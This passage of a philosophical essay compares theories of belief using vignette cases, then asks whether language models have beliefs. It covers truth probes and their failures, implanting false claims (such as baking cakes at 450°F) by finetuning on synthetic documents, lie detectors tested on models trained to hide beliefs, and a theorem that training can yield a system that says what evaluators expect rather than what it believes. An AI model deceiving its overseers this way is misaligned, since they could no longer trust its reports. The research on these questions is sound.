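| Otto: the museum is on 53rd Street | in between, while he has the notebook | no, until he looks it up | yes, if looking it up is part of his deliberation |
| Kate: Elizabeth died in 1603 | in between | yes, if a memory guided her answer | no, during the last minute |

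Mrs T is a hard case for the second and third views, even with a complete record of her brain. If someone offered her a prize for saying what happened to McKinley, she would confidently say "assassinated" and expect to win. She seems to take it as given that he was assassinated, but she might only take it as given that "assassinated" is the right word to say. Weatherson doesn't claim that his conditions could settle this, because he says they assume a good deal about the contents of a person's other mental states. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum need to know what the stored item means, but in Stich's story Mrs T has kept the item and lost nearly everything that once went with it.

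Juliet's entry in the last column depends on whether she already assumes that athletes are as capable as others, which her behaviour alone might not reveal. She is in her office, deciding how much to explain to a football player. If she would explain less on that assumption, then she isn't already making it, and she doesn't believe it at that moment. But she may talk down to him out of habit, even with the assumption spelled out for her. In that case, her behaviour is no evidence of whether she was already making it.

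### Whether more facts would settle it

Some of the disagreement about Kate may come from a gap in the story. We know she wrote the right date, but not whether a memory led her to it or she was lucky. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel assume it was a memory. The neuroscientists could check by running her algorithm again from the start of the week, with a textbook that says 1613. If she still writes "1603", she was probably lucky. If she panics and writes "1613", what she studied guided her answer, and people who said she didn't believe the date because they took it for a lucky guess might change their answer.

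The other three cases have no such gap, or only a small one. We already know how Juliet talks and behaves, and philosophers who agree about everything in Otto's brain and notebook still disagree about what he believes. Further facts might help in another way, though. Stich compares couches with diamonds. We can learn a lot about what counts as a couch by showing people furniture and asking which pieces are couches. Showing them sparkling stones and asking which are diamonds teaches us much less about what counts as a diamond, because that depends on what the stones are made of, and most people can't tell.

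If "belief" is like "diamond", psychologists may discover what beliefs are, and ordinary speakers may be wrong about Otto, just as they can mistake glass for diamond. This is the best argument that speakers only lack information, and it suits Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, who expect psychology to show that beliefs are stored representations. But it works only if most of the clear cases of belief involve the same kind of state. Mineralogists found that people had been using "jade" for two different minerals. Studying the stones more closely couldn't settle whether both should count as jade, and people kept calling both by that name.

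### Fish, whales and beliefs

Someone might conclude from this disagreement that nobody can define belief rigorously. The survey does show that even a carefully written definition, if it has to answer yes or no about Kate, will contradict either the 11 people who said she believed the date or the 19 who said she didn't.

A definition of belief can be rigorous even if not everyone agrees with it. Suppose we list ten dispositions that go with believing that athletes are as capable as others, such as saying so when asked and not being surprised by their good essays. We stipulate that a person with eight or more believes it, a person with two or fewer doesn't, and everyone else is in between. Two neuroscientists with the record of Juliet's brain could count her dispositions and reach the same verdict. These cutoffs are as arbitrary as the rule about digits in the torch robot's memory, but the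 example shows that "in between" can be an exact answer.

Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel add that unclear cases can be evidence for a theory. If two theories agree about all the clear cases, but only one of them predicts which cases people will find unclear, that theory has an advantage. Schwitzgebel's account predicts hesitation about someone whose dispositions are divided, like Juliet or Kate. Someone who thinks beliefs are stored representations has to explain the hesitation another way, perhaps by saying that speakers can't see what is stored.

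The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term *explication* for replacing an inexact word with an exact one. In his example, people once counted whales as "fish" because whales live in the sea and swim. Zoologists adopted a narrower meaning that excludes whales, because they could then say many more things that were true of all fish. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Carnap wrote that the replacement should be similar to the old idea, though it needn't be very similar, and should be exact, fruitful and as simple as the other requirements allow.

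Weatherson openly uses "belief" in one sense, for the state of mind that amounts to knowledge when things go well. He leaves aside how closely this matches the ordinary words "believes" and "thinks". In his example, a television panellist says "I think Tranmere will win" about a football tournament. The panellist may mean only that Tranmere is more likely to win than any other single team, which could be true even if its chance were quite small. In Weatherson's sense, the panellist doesn't believe that Tranmere will win, because nobody sensible would make plans on that basis. Rose and Schaffer also select one sense when they ask people specifically about dispositional belief.

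P. F. Strawson objected to Carnap that replacing an everyday idea with a scientific one doesn't help someone puzzled by the everyday idea, because the replacement changes the subject. He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart. The objection has some force here. If Otto's wife asks whether he believes she is coming home on Friday, she may want to know whether he is looking forward to it, and "yes, it is in the notebook" would be a poor answer.

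But she can't get a better definition from ordinary usage if speakers disagree about what that usage is. The four cases therefore support Carnap more than they support either of the other explanations. Missing facts may explain part of the disagreement about Kate, but very little of the disagreement about Otto. A rigorous definition is possible, but one that gives an answer in every case will contradict some competent speakers. One such definition can still be better than another for a given purpose, as the zoologists' concept of a fish is better for studying animals but not for planning meals.

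Juliet's colleagues could use her record to work out what mark she would give each essay with the student's name showing and with it hidden. They could then decide to hide the names without agreeing on what she believes. A football player would find it harder to settle whether she was sincere when she said that athletes are as capable as other students, because being sincere usually means saying what you believe. He could learn from the record that she says the same in private, when she has nothing to gain, and that she would be surprised if he wrote the best essay. He would still have to decide which of these facts mattered to whether she was sincere.

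## Language models, whose programs are known and whose beliefs are disputed

Nobody has a complete record of Juliet's brain, but developers have the complete program of a language model, which will also say that athletes are as capable as other students. A language model continues a text. It splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. It then passes the embeddings through a series of layers, each of which recalculates every embedding using those of the earlier tokens. It uses the last embedding to calculate a probability for each token that could come next. The numbers it uses in these calculations are its weights. Meta's LLaMA 30b has 33 billion weights and 60 layers.

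The developers of a language model can calculate exactly how likely it is to continue "Mike Trout plays for the" with "Angels". Researchers still disagree about whether the model believes that Trout plays for the Angels, or believes anything at all.

### Having the weights and understanding them

A language model's developers know its program as billions of numbers, but they lack a description of it that they can understand, such as "this part keeps track of who is speaking". Similarly, a librarian who can't read Hungarian can find any letter in a Hungarian detective novel without knowing who the murderer is.

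The three claims about algorithms and beliefs differ in what knowledge they require. Ada's claim, that the algorithm fixes the beliefs, requires none, because if the weights determine what the model believes, they do so even if nobody looks at them. Cleo, who thinks prediction makes talk of belief unnecessary, only needs to have the weights and run them. But each run covers only one text, as McCarthy pointed out about simulation in general, and nobody can run the model on every text a customer might type.

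Ben thinks people can tell what a system believes from its program, so he needs a description of the program that he can understand. The torch robot's flip program has only two states, and anyone who also knows the house can say what each state corresponds to. Nobody can do this with a language model's 33 billion weights. People may therefore disagree about a language model because they don't understand its program, because they define belief differently, or both. Better tools for studying the weights would help only with the first problem.

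### Whether a word predictor needs beliefs

Some critics think we already understand language models well enough to say that they don't have beliefs. Emily Bender and colleagues called a language model a "stochastic parrot", which stitches together pieces of language according to how they usually combine, without reference to meaning. Murray Shanahan argued that a basic language model only predicts sequences of words, so it can't care whether they are true. He allowed that it may contain knowledge, but only as an encyclopaedia does, and we speak figuratively when we say "Wikipedia knew that Burundi was south of Rwanda".

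Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reply that beliefs might help a model predict words. People also form beliefs while pursuing other goals. Someone who only wants to get from Prague to Toronto will do better with accurate beliefs about where the airports are. In the published version (2024), they compare a model to someone predicting coin tosses, who sees only heads and tails but can do better by estimating the coin's bias, which nobody can see directly. A model might likewise predict text better by keeping track of the things the text is about.

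Levinstein and Herrmann would call an internal state a belief if it tracks the truth and guides what the system does. Whether a given model has such states is then "largely an empirical question". This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that predicting words rules out belief, but it doesn't show that any model has beliefs. Predicting text well often depends on what people write, whether or not it is true. For example, "three seconds" is often a good prediction of what follows "a goldfish has a memory of", although the claim is false. The question is also empirical only because Levinstein and Herrmann have already said what would count as a belief, which Ada thinks somebody must do.

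Shanahan also requires a believer to be able to revise its beliefs in light of evidence. Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that this is necessary. They add that a model changes during training, and can use new information in the text it is continuing, though only for that conversation.

Another objection is that a model's words refer to nothing because it has been trained only on words. The published version mentions two kinds of answer. Some philosophers argue that a speaker's words can refer to things because of facts outside the speaker. If the same is true of language models, two models with identical weights could have beliefs about different things, like the coin machine in the United States and in Panama, which would count against Ada's claim. Others argue that a concept gets its meaning from how it relates to the model's other concepts, which would leave her claim intact.

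### Looking for truth among the numbers

A *probe* is a small program that takes a language model's internal embedding of a sentence and estimates whether the sentence is true. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on thousands of labelled statements, such as "The hyena has a freshwater habitat" (false). The probes did fairly well when tested on subjects that were not in the training set.

Levinstein and Herrmann repeated this with LLaMA 30b, using embeddings from three of the later layers. They then added negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", about half of which were true.

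| Statements in the test | Statements in the probe's training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | other subjects, almost no negations | 81–83% |
| Negated scientific facts | other subjects, almost no negations | 37–41% |
| Negated scientific facts | all subjects, plus negated statements about companies | 53–60% |
| Companies | other subjects, almost no negations | 72–77% |
| Negated statements about companies | other subjects, almost no negations | 43–56% |
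| Negated statements about companies | all subjects, plus negated scientific facts | 57–63% |

Most of these probes did worse than chance on negated statements when their training included no negations. Adding some negations helped surprisingly little, even though the training data also included the original version of every test statement. The probes were probably detecting something that correlates with truth in simple sentences but not in general.

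More training data might solve the problem with negations, but people can only train a probe on sentences they can label with confidence. On such sentences, "true" nearly always coincides with "true and easy to check online" or "true and commonly believed". A probe that detects one of these narrower properties instead of truth will do very well on those sentences but fail on the ones people want to use it for, whose truth nobody knows.

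Collin Burns and colleagues tried to avoid labels altogether. Their method gives a probe pairs of sentences, one the negation of the other. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's numbers for the two sentences, training makes

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

as small as possible. The first term is small when the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second prevents the probe from answering 0.5 every time.

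When Levinstein and Herrmann tried this method, the probes for the last layer gave an average of 0.968 to sentences without a negation and 0.035 to sentences with one. A pair with those numbers scores about 0.001, which is almost perfect, but the probes had only learned to detect the word "not", and their accuracy was 55%. A better method might keep the probes from relying on grammar, but consistency alone still wouldn't identify truth, because the probability that a sentence is both true and commonly believed and the probability that it isn't both also add up to 1.

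Even an accurate probe might not reveal what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle and predicting the opposite, because the uncle is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on his answers, but he believes the opposite and buys shares accordingly. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. An internal pattern represents something only if the pattern carries information about that thing, the system *uses* the pattern in its task, and the pattern can be wrong. An engineer can check the second condition by changing the pattern and seeing whether the output changes, much as changing the variable x17 changed which colour a robot pursued.

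These experiments used an early model, but later probes have similar trouble. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four lie detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say. Three detectors, which used the models' internal states or output probabilities, did much worse on these models than on models simply told to lie. The fourth, which read the reasoning the models wrote before answering, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But Cooney had also used written reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs, which partly explains why that detector did well.

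Role-play also raises the question of whose beliefs a probe should find. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models playing characters who reject well-known facts, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight probes they tested failed to identify the false answers reliably. This counts as a failure to find the model's own beliefs only if the model has beliefs of its own while it plays a character.

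### Teaching a model to bake cakes at 450 degrees

Researchers can also implant a falsehood and see how far it spreads. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with 24 false claims, one of which was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. They measured *belief depth*, which is how much an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in its original training. They compared three ways of implanting claims in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one claim at a time:

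- *Prompting.* They had another model write 20 instructions designed to convince Llama of the claim, and used the most effective.
- *Mechanistic editing.* They altered selected weights to replace one detail with another, such as 350°F with 450°F.
- *Synthetic document finetuning.* They trained the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, from a world where the claim is true. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages so that the model wouldn't bring up the claim all the time.

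They tested whether the claim spread by asking the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment, tasks that involved the claim only indirectly. Prompting and invented documents worked well, except on the most absurd claims. Mechanistic editing often changed one consequence of a claim and left the others unchanged.

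They then tried to talk the model out of the claim. They told it that someone had just trained it on something false, asked it to find the mistake in a passage, and had another model argue with it over four turns. Prompted models often gave the claim up, whereas models trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model. Longer reasoning made little difference. In a test of six claims with another model, Qwen3-32B, up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning didn't consistently weaken them. In one case, Qwen noted that 350°F is common advice but still chose 450°F.

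Finally, Slocum and colleagues examined the models' internal activations with an ordinary truth probe, trained on 200 general-knowledge questions. The probe tended to classify the implanted claims as true and the real facts they replaced as false. It did this for prompted models too, although those models soon dropped the claims under pressure. So a probe of this kind can't distinguish claims that a model will maintain under pressure from claims that it will drop.

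They also built a stricter probe. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model and added 20 subjects they hadn't implanted. They then trained the probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested whether it could detect falsehood in the remaining one. The table gives the results for training on documents.

| Kind of claim | Example | When challenged (large model) | Stricter probe (small model) |
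|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | usually kept | missed all of them |
| Earlier event | the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | usually kept | missed three out of five |
| Technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | usually kept | detected them |
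| Obvious falsehood | gravity follows an inverse cube law | sometimes abandoned | detected them |

Detecting a claim this way doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have been detecting those words.

The model that learned the false law of gravity is the hardest to classify. It used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, and the law affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when someone showed it a passage stating the law and asked what was wrong, it could identify the law as false. Schwitzgebel would probably call this in-between believing.

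### Acting as though a statement were true

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a substitute for belief that doesn't require inspecting a model's weights. They say a system *accepts* a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement is true, and would act differently if it observed that the statement is false.

Suppose a bakery uses a language model to take orders. A customer asks to collect a cake at seven, and the model refuses. The developers can test why without understanding the model's weights. They run it again with a notice in its input saying that the shop closes at six, and it still refuses. When the notice says eight instead, it agrees. So in the original conversation, the model accepted that the shop closes at six.

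Suppose the bakery has trained the model to answer every question about politics with "I can only discuss cakes". If a customer asks whether the mayor won the election, the model gives that reply whether its input says she won or lost, so the definition doesn't settle whether it believes she won. Its weights may still contain the result, and the model might use that information if someone ordered a cake for the new mayor. Whether a system accepts a piece of information therefore depends on which decision we look at, and if it never acts on the information, it doesn't accept it.

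With a language model, we also have to decide what counts as observing something. Everything reaches the model as text, and a notice saying that the shop closes at eight might come from the owner or from a customer who hopes it does. The prompted models in the cake experiment acted on the information in their prompt until somebody challenged it, which suggests they treated it as a claim and not as something they had observed.

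### What good answers cannot guarantee

A system may also say something other than what it believes. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, ask whether developers can train a system not to do this by rewarding good answers. They represent the system's beliefs as a causal model, a diagram of what influences what, with probabilities attached. This model may differ from the true causal model of the world.

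Their example is a football referee who relies on linesmen to tell him whether a player is offside. In a trusting referee's model, an arrow leads from the player's position to the linesmen's report. A suspicious referee thinks the linesmen have taken bribes, so his model has no such arrow. If the linesmen correctly report that a player is onside, the suspicious referee may still call him offside. His answer is false but honest, because it is what he thinks most likely.

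On this definition, an answer is *honest* if no other answer is more probable according to the system's own model. If a system gives sunshine a probability of 0.6, and rain and fog 0.2 each, the honest answer is "sunshine". Honesty in this sense requires less than belief in Weatherson's sense, since the system may not take sunshine as given when it makes plans.

The impossibility result concerns questions that the people doing the training can't always answer. Suppose an engineer trains a system to say whether pieces of code are correct, and rewards it when it agrees with the engineer's own judgement. Two kinds of system would get full marks:

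- The *honest system* says whether it thinks the code is correct.
- The *evaluation simulator* says whatever it thinks the engineer would say.

If the engineer never makes a mistake during training, the honest system and the simulator give the same answers there. They differ only later, when the code has a fault too subtle for the engineer to find and the honest system answers "incorrect" while the simulator answers "correct". Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in some situation outside training, a training method that could produce any system with the best possible training performance may produce the simulator.

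If the engineer makes mistakes in training and the system can learn to predict them, it must repeat those mistakes to perform best. Under some further technical assumptions, every best-performing system is therefore dishonest.

The theorem assumes that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, that every question clearly refers to one of them, and that the system is never wrong about what it observes. These assumptions make the developers' task easier, so dropping them wouldn't make honesty easier to guarantee. The most important assumption is that the training method doesn't favour any system over others that perform equally well. Real training may favour one kind of system, perhaps because it is simpler. The theorem shows that good answers in training don't guarantee honesty, but it doesn't show which kind of system real training favours or how likely it is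 to produce the simulator.

The two systems might have identical causal models, and so share every belief about the code, but want different things. Their complete policies still differ, because they give different answers about the subtle fault. But developers who see the answer "correct" and can't find the fault themselves don't know whether the system has missed it too. To find out, they would have to locate its causal model in the weights. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only methods that judge a system by its behaviour. Friedl and colleagues cite theorems that link capability to world models as a reason to think the causal model is there, at least implicitly. As with the robot and the sticky door, though, a system's policy can contain this information even if no part of the system stores it.

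### Tables of small circuits

One argument, made in March 2026, is that language models contain nothing so unified, because they are giant lookup tables of shallow circuits. On this description, a model contains a vast number of small procedures, each only a few steps long, and the text it receives determines which ones run. It might have one procedure for cake recipes and another for oven settings, with no single belief about baking that both use.

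A language model can't be a table of *answers* like Block's conversation machine. LLaMA 30b has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 33 trillion possible texts of just three tokens, or about a thousand for each of the model's weights. The model therefore has to use the same weights for many different texts, so Block's argument against his machine doesn't automatically apply to the model.

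The circuits may also be deeper than they look. LLaMA's 60 layers limit how many sequential steps it can compute before producing a token. But each token becomes part of the input for the next, so 1,000 tokens of written reasoning can involve 60,000 layers of sequential computation. This reply works only if the model's later computation depends on the reasoning it has written.

The experiments with implanted claims give some support to both sides. When mechanistic editing changes one consequence of a claim and leaves the rest, each consequence seems to have its own entry in a table. Training on documents also changes distant consequences, which suggests that the consequences share a source. But Slocum and colleagues found that this training works largely because the documents are so varied, and varied documents might just rewrite more of the entries.

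Better evidence that a model is not a lookup table would be a single internal state that many procedures use. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found individual units in language models that encode positions in space and time, and the same representations cover both cities and landmarks. This makes it less likely that every subject has a separate entry, though researchers would still have to show that the model uses these units when it gives directions. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) suggests that language models may combine statistical pattern matching with richer representations. If so, a model could have beliefs about some subjects and only match patterns on others.

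### Whether a language model is an agent

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) argues that some AI systems may be intentional agents, meaning that they act on beliefs and desires. He holds that free will requires intentional agency, alternatives to choose from, and control over one's actions.

He considers several reasons to deny that language models are agents. They may give inconsistent answers to different people, which suggests that they have no stable beliefs. They may be stochastic parrots. Talking about their goals may be a convenient way to describe what is really just an algorithm. And they usually do nothing until someone prompts them.

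List answers the first two objections with Levinstein and Herrmann's argument that predicting words may produce states that work as beliefs, and with Gurnee and Tegmark's results. These replies allow for agency but don't show that any inconsistent chatbot has it. He answers the objection about algorithms by pointing out that we can describe a person as a collection of cells, but we still can't explain how she votes without mentioning what she wants. He compares a system that waits for prompts to a hibernating animal, whose agency is only dormant.

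He takes the success of explaining a system as an agent to be evidence that it is one, whereas Dennett thinks being an agent *consists* in being easy to explain as one. A driving licence is similarly evidence that someone can drive, but it isn't what makes them able to. Treating this success as evidence lets him say that a system's agency is real and not just an observer's interpretation.

He doesn't want to attribute free will to thermostats or chess computers, so he requires the explanation in terms of choice to be clearly better than any other. He thinks a chess computer fails this test because we can describe it as a machine with a fixed rule that takes it from each position to the next. But he admits in a footnote that if the rule has to mention the computer's objective, we may not have removed choice from the explanation. A rule such as "play the move that scores highest" does mention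 an objective.

List also says that if an AI system is so complex that explaining it without mentioning intentions is practically impossible, we may have as good a reason to attribute free will to it as we have to attribute it to people. Language models may well meet this condition now, since their developers can calculate what they will do but can rarely explain it. If researchers later found a short mechanical explanation of one model, then on List's view they would lose a reason to call it an agent, even though the model itself hadn't changed. He can accept this, because evidence can turn out to be misleading, but it means he can't yet say whether today's models are agents or only machines that nobody understands.
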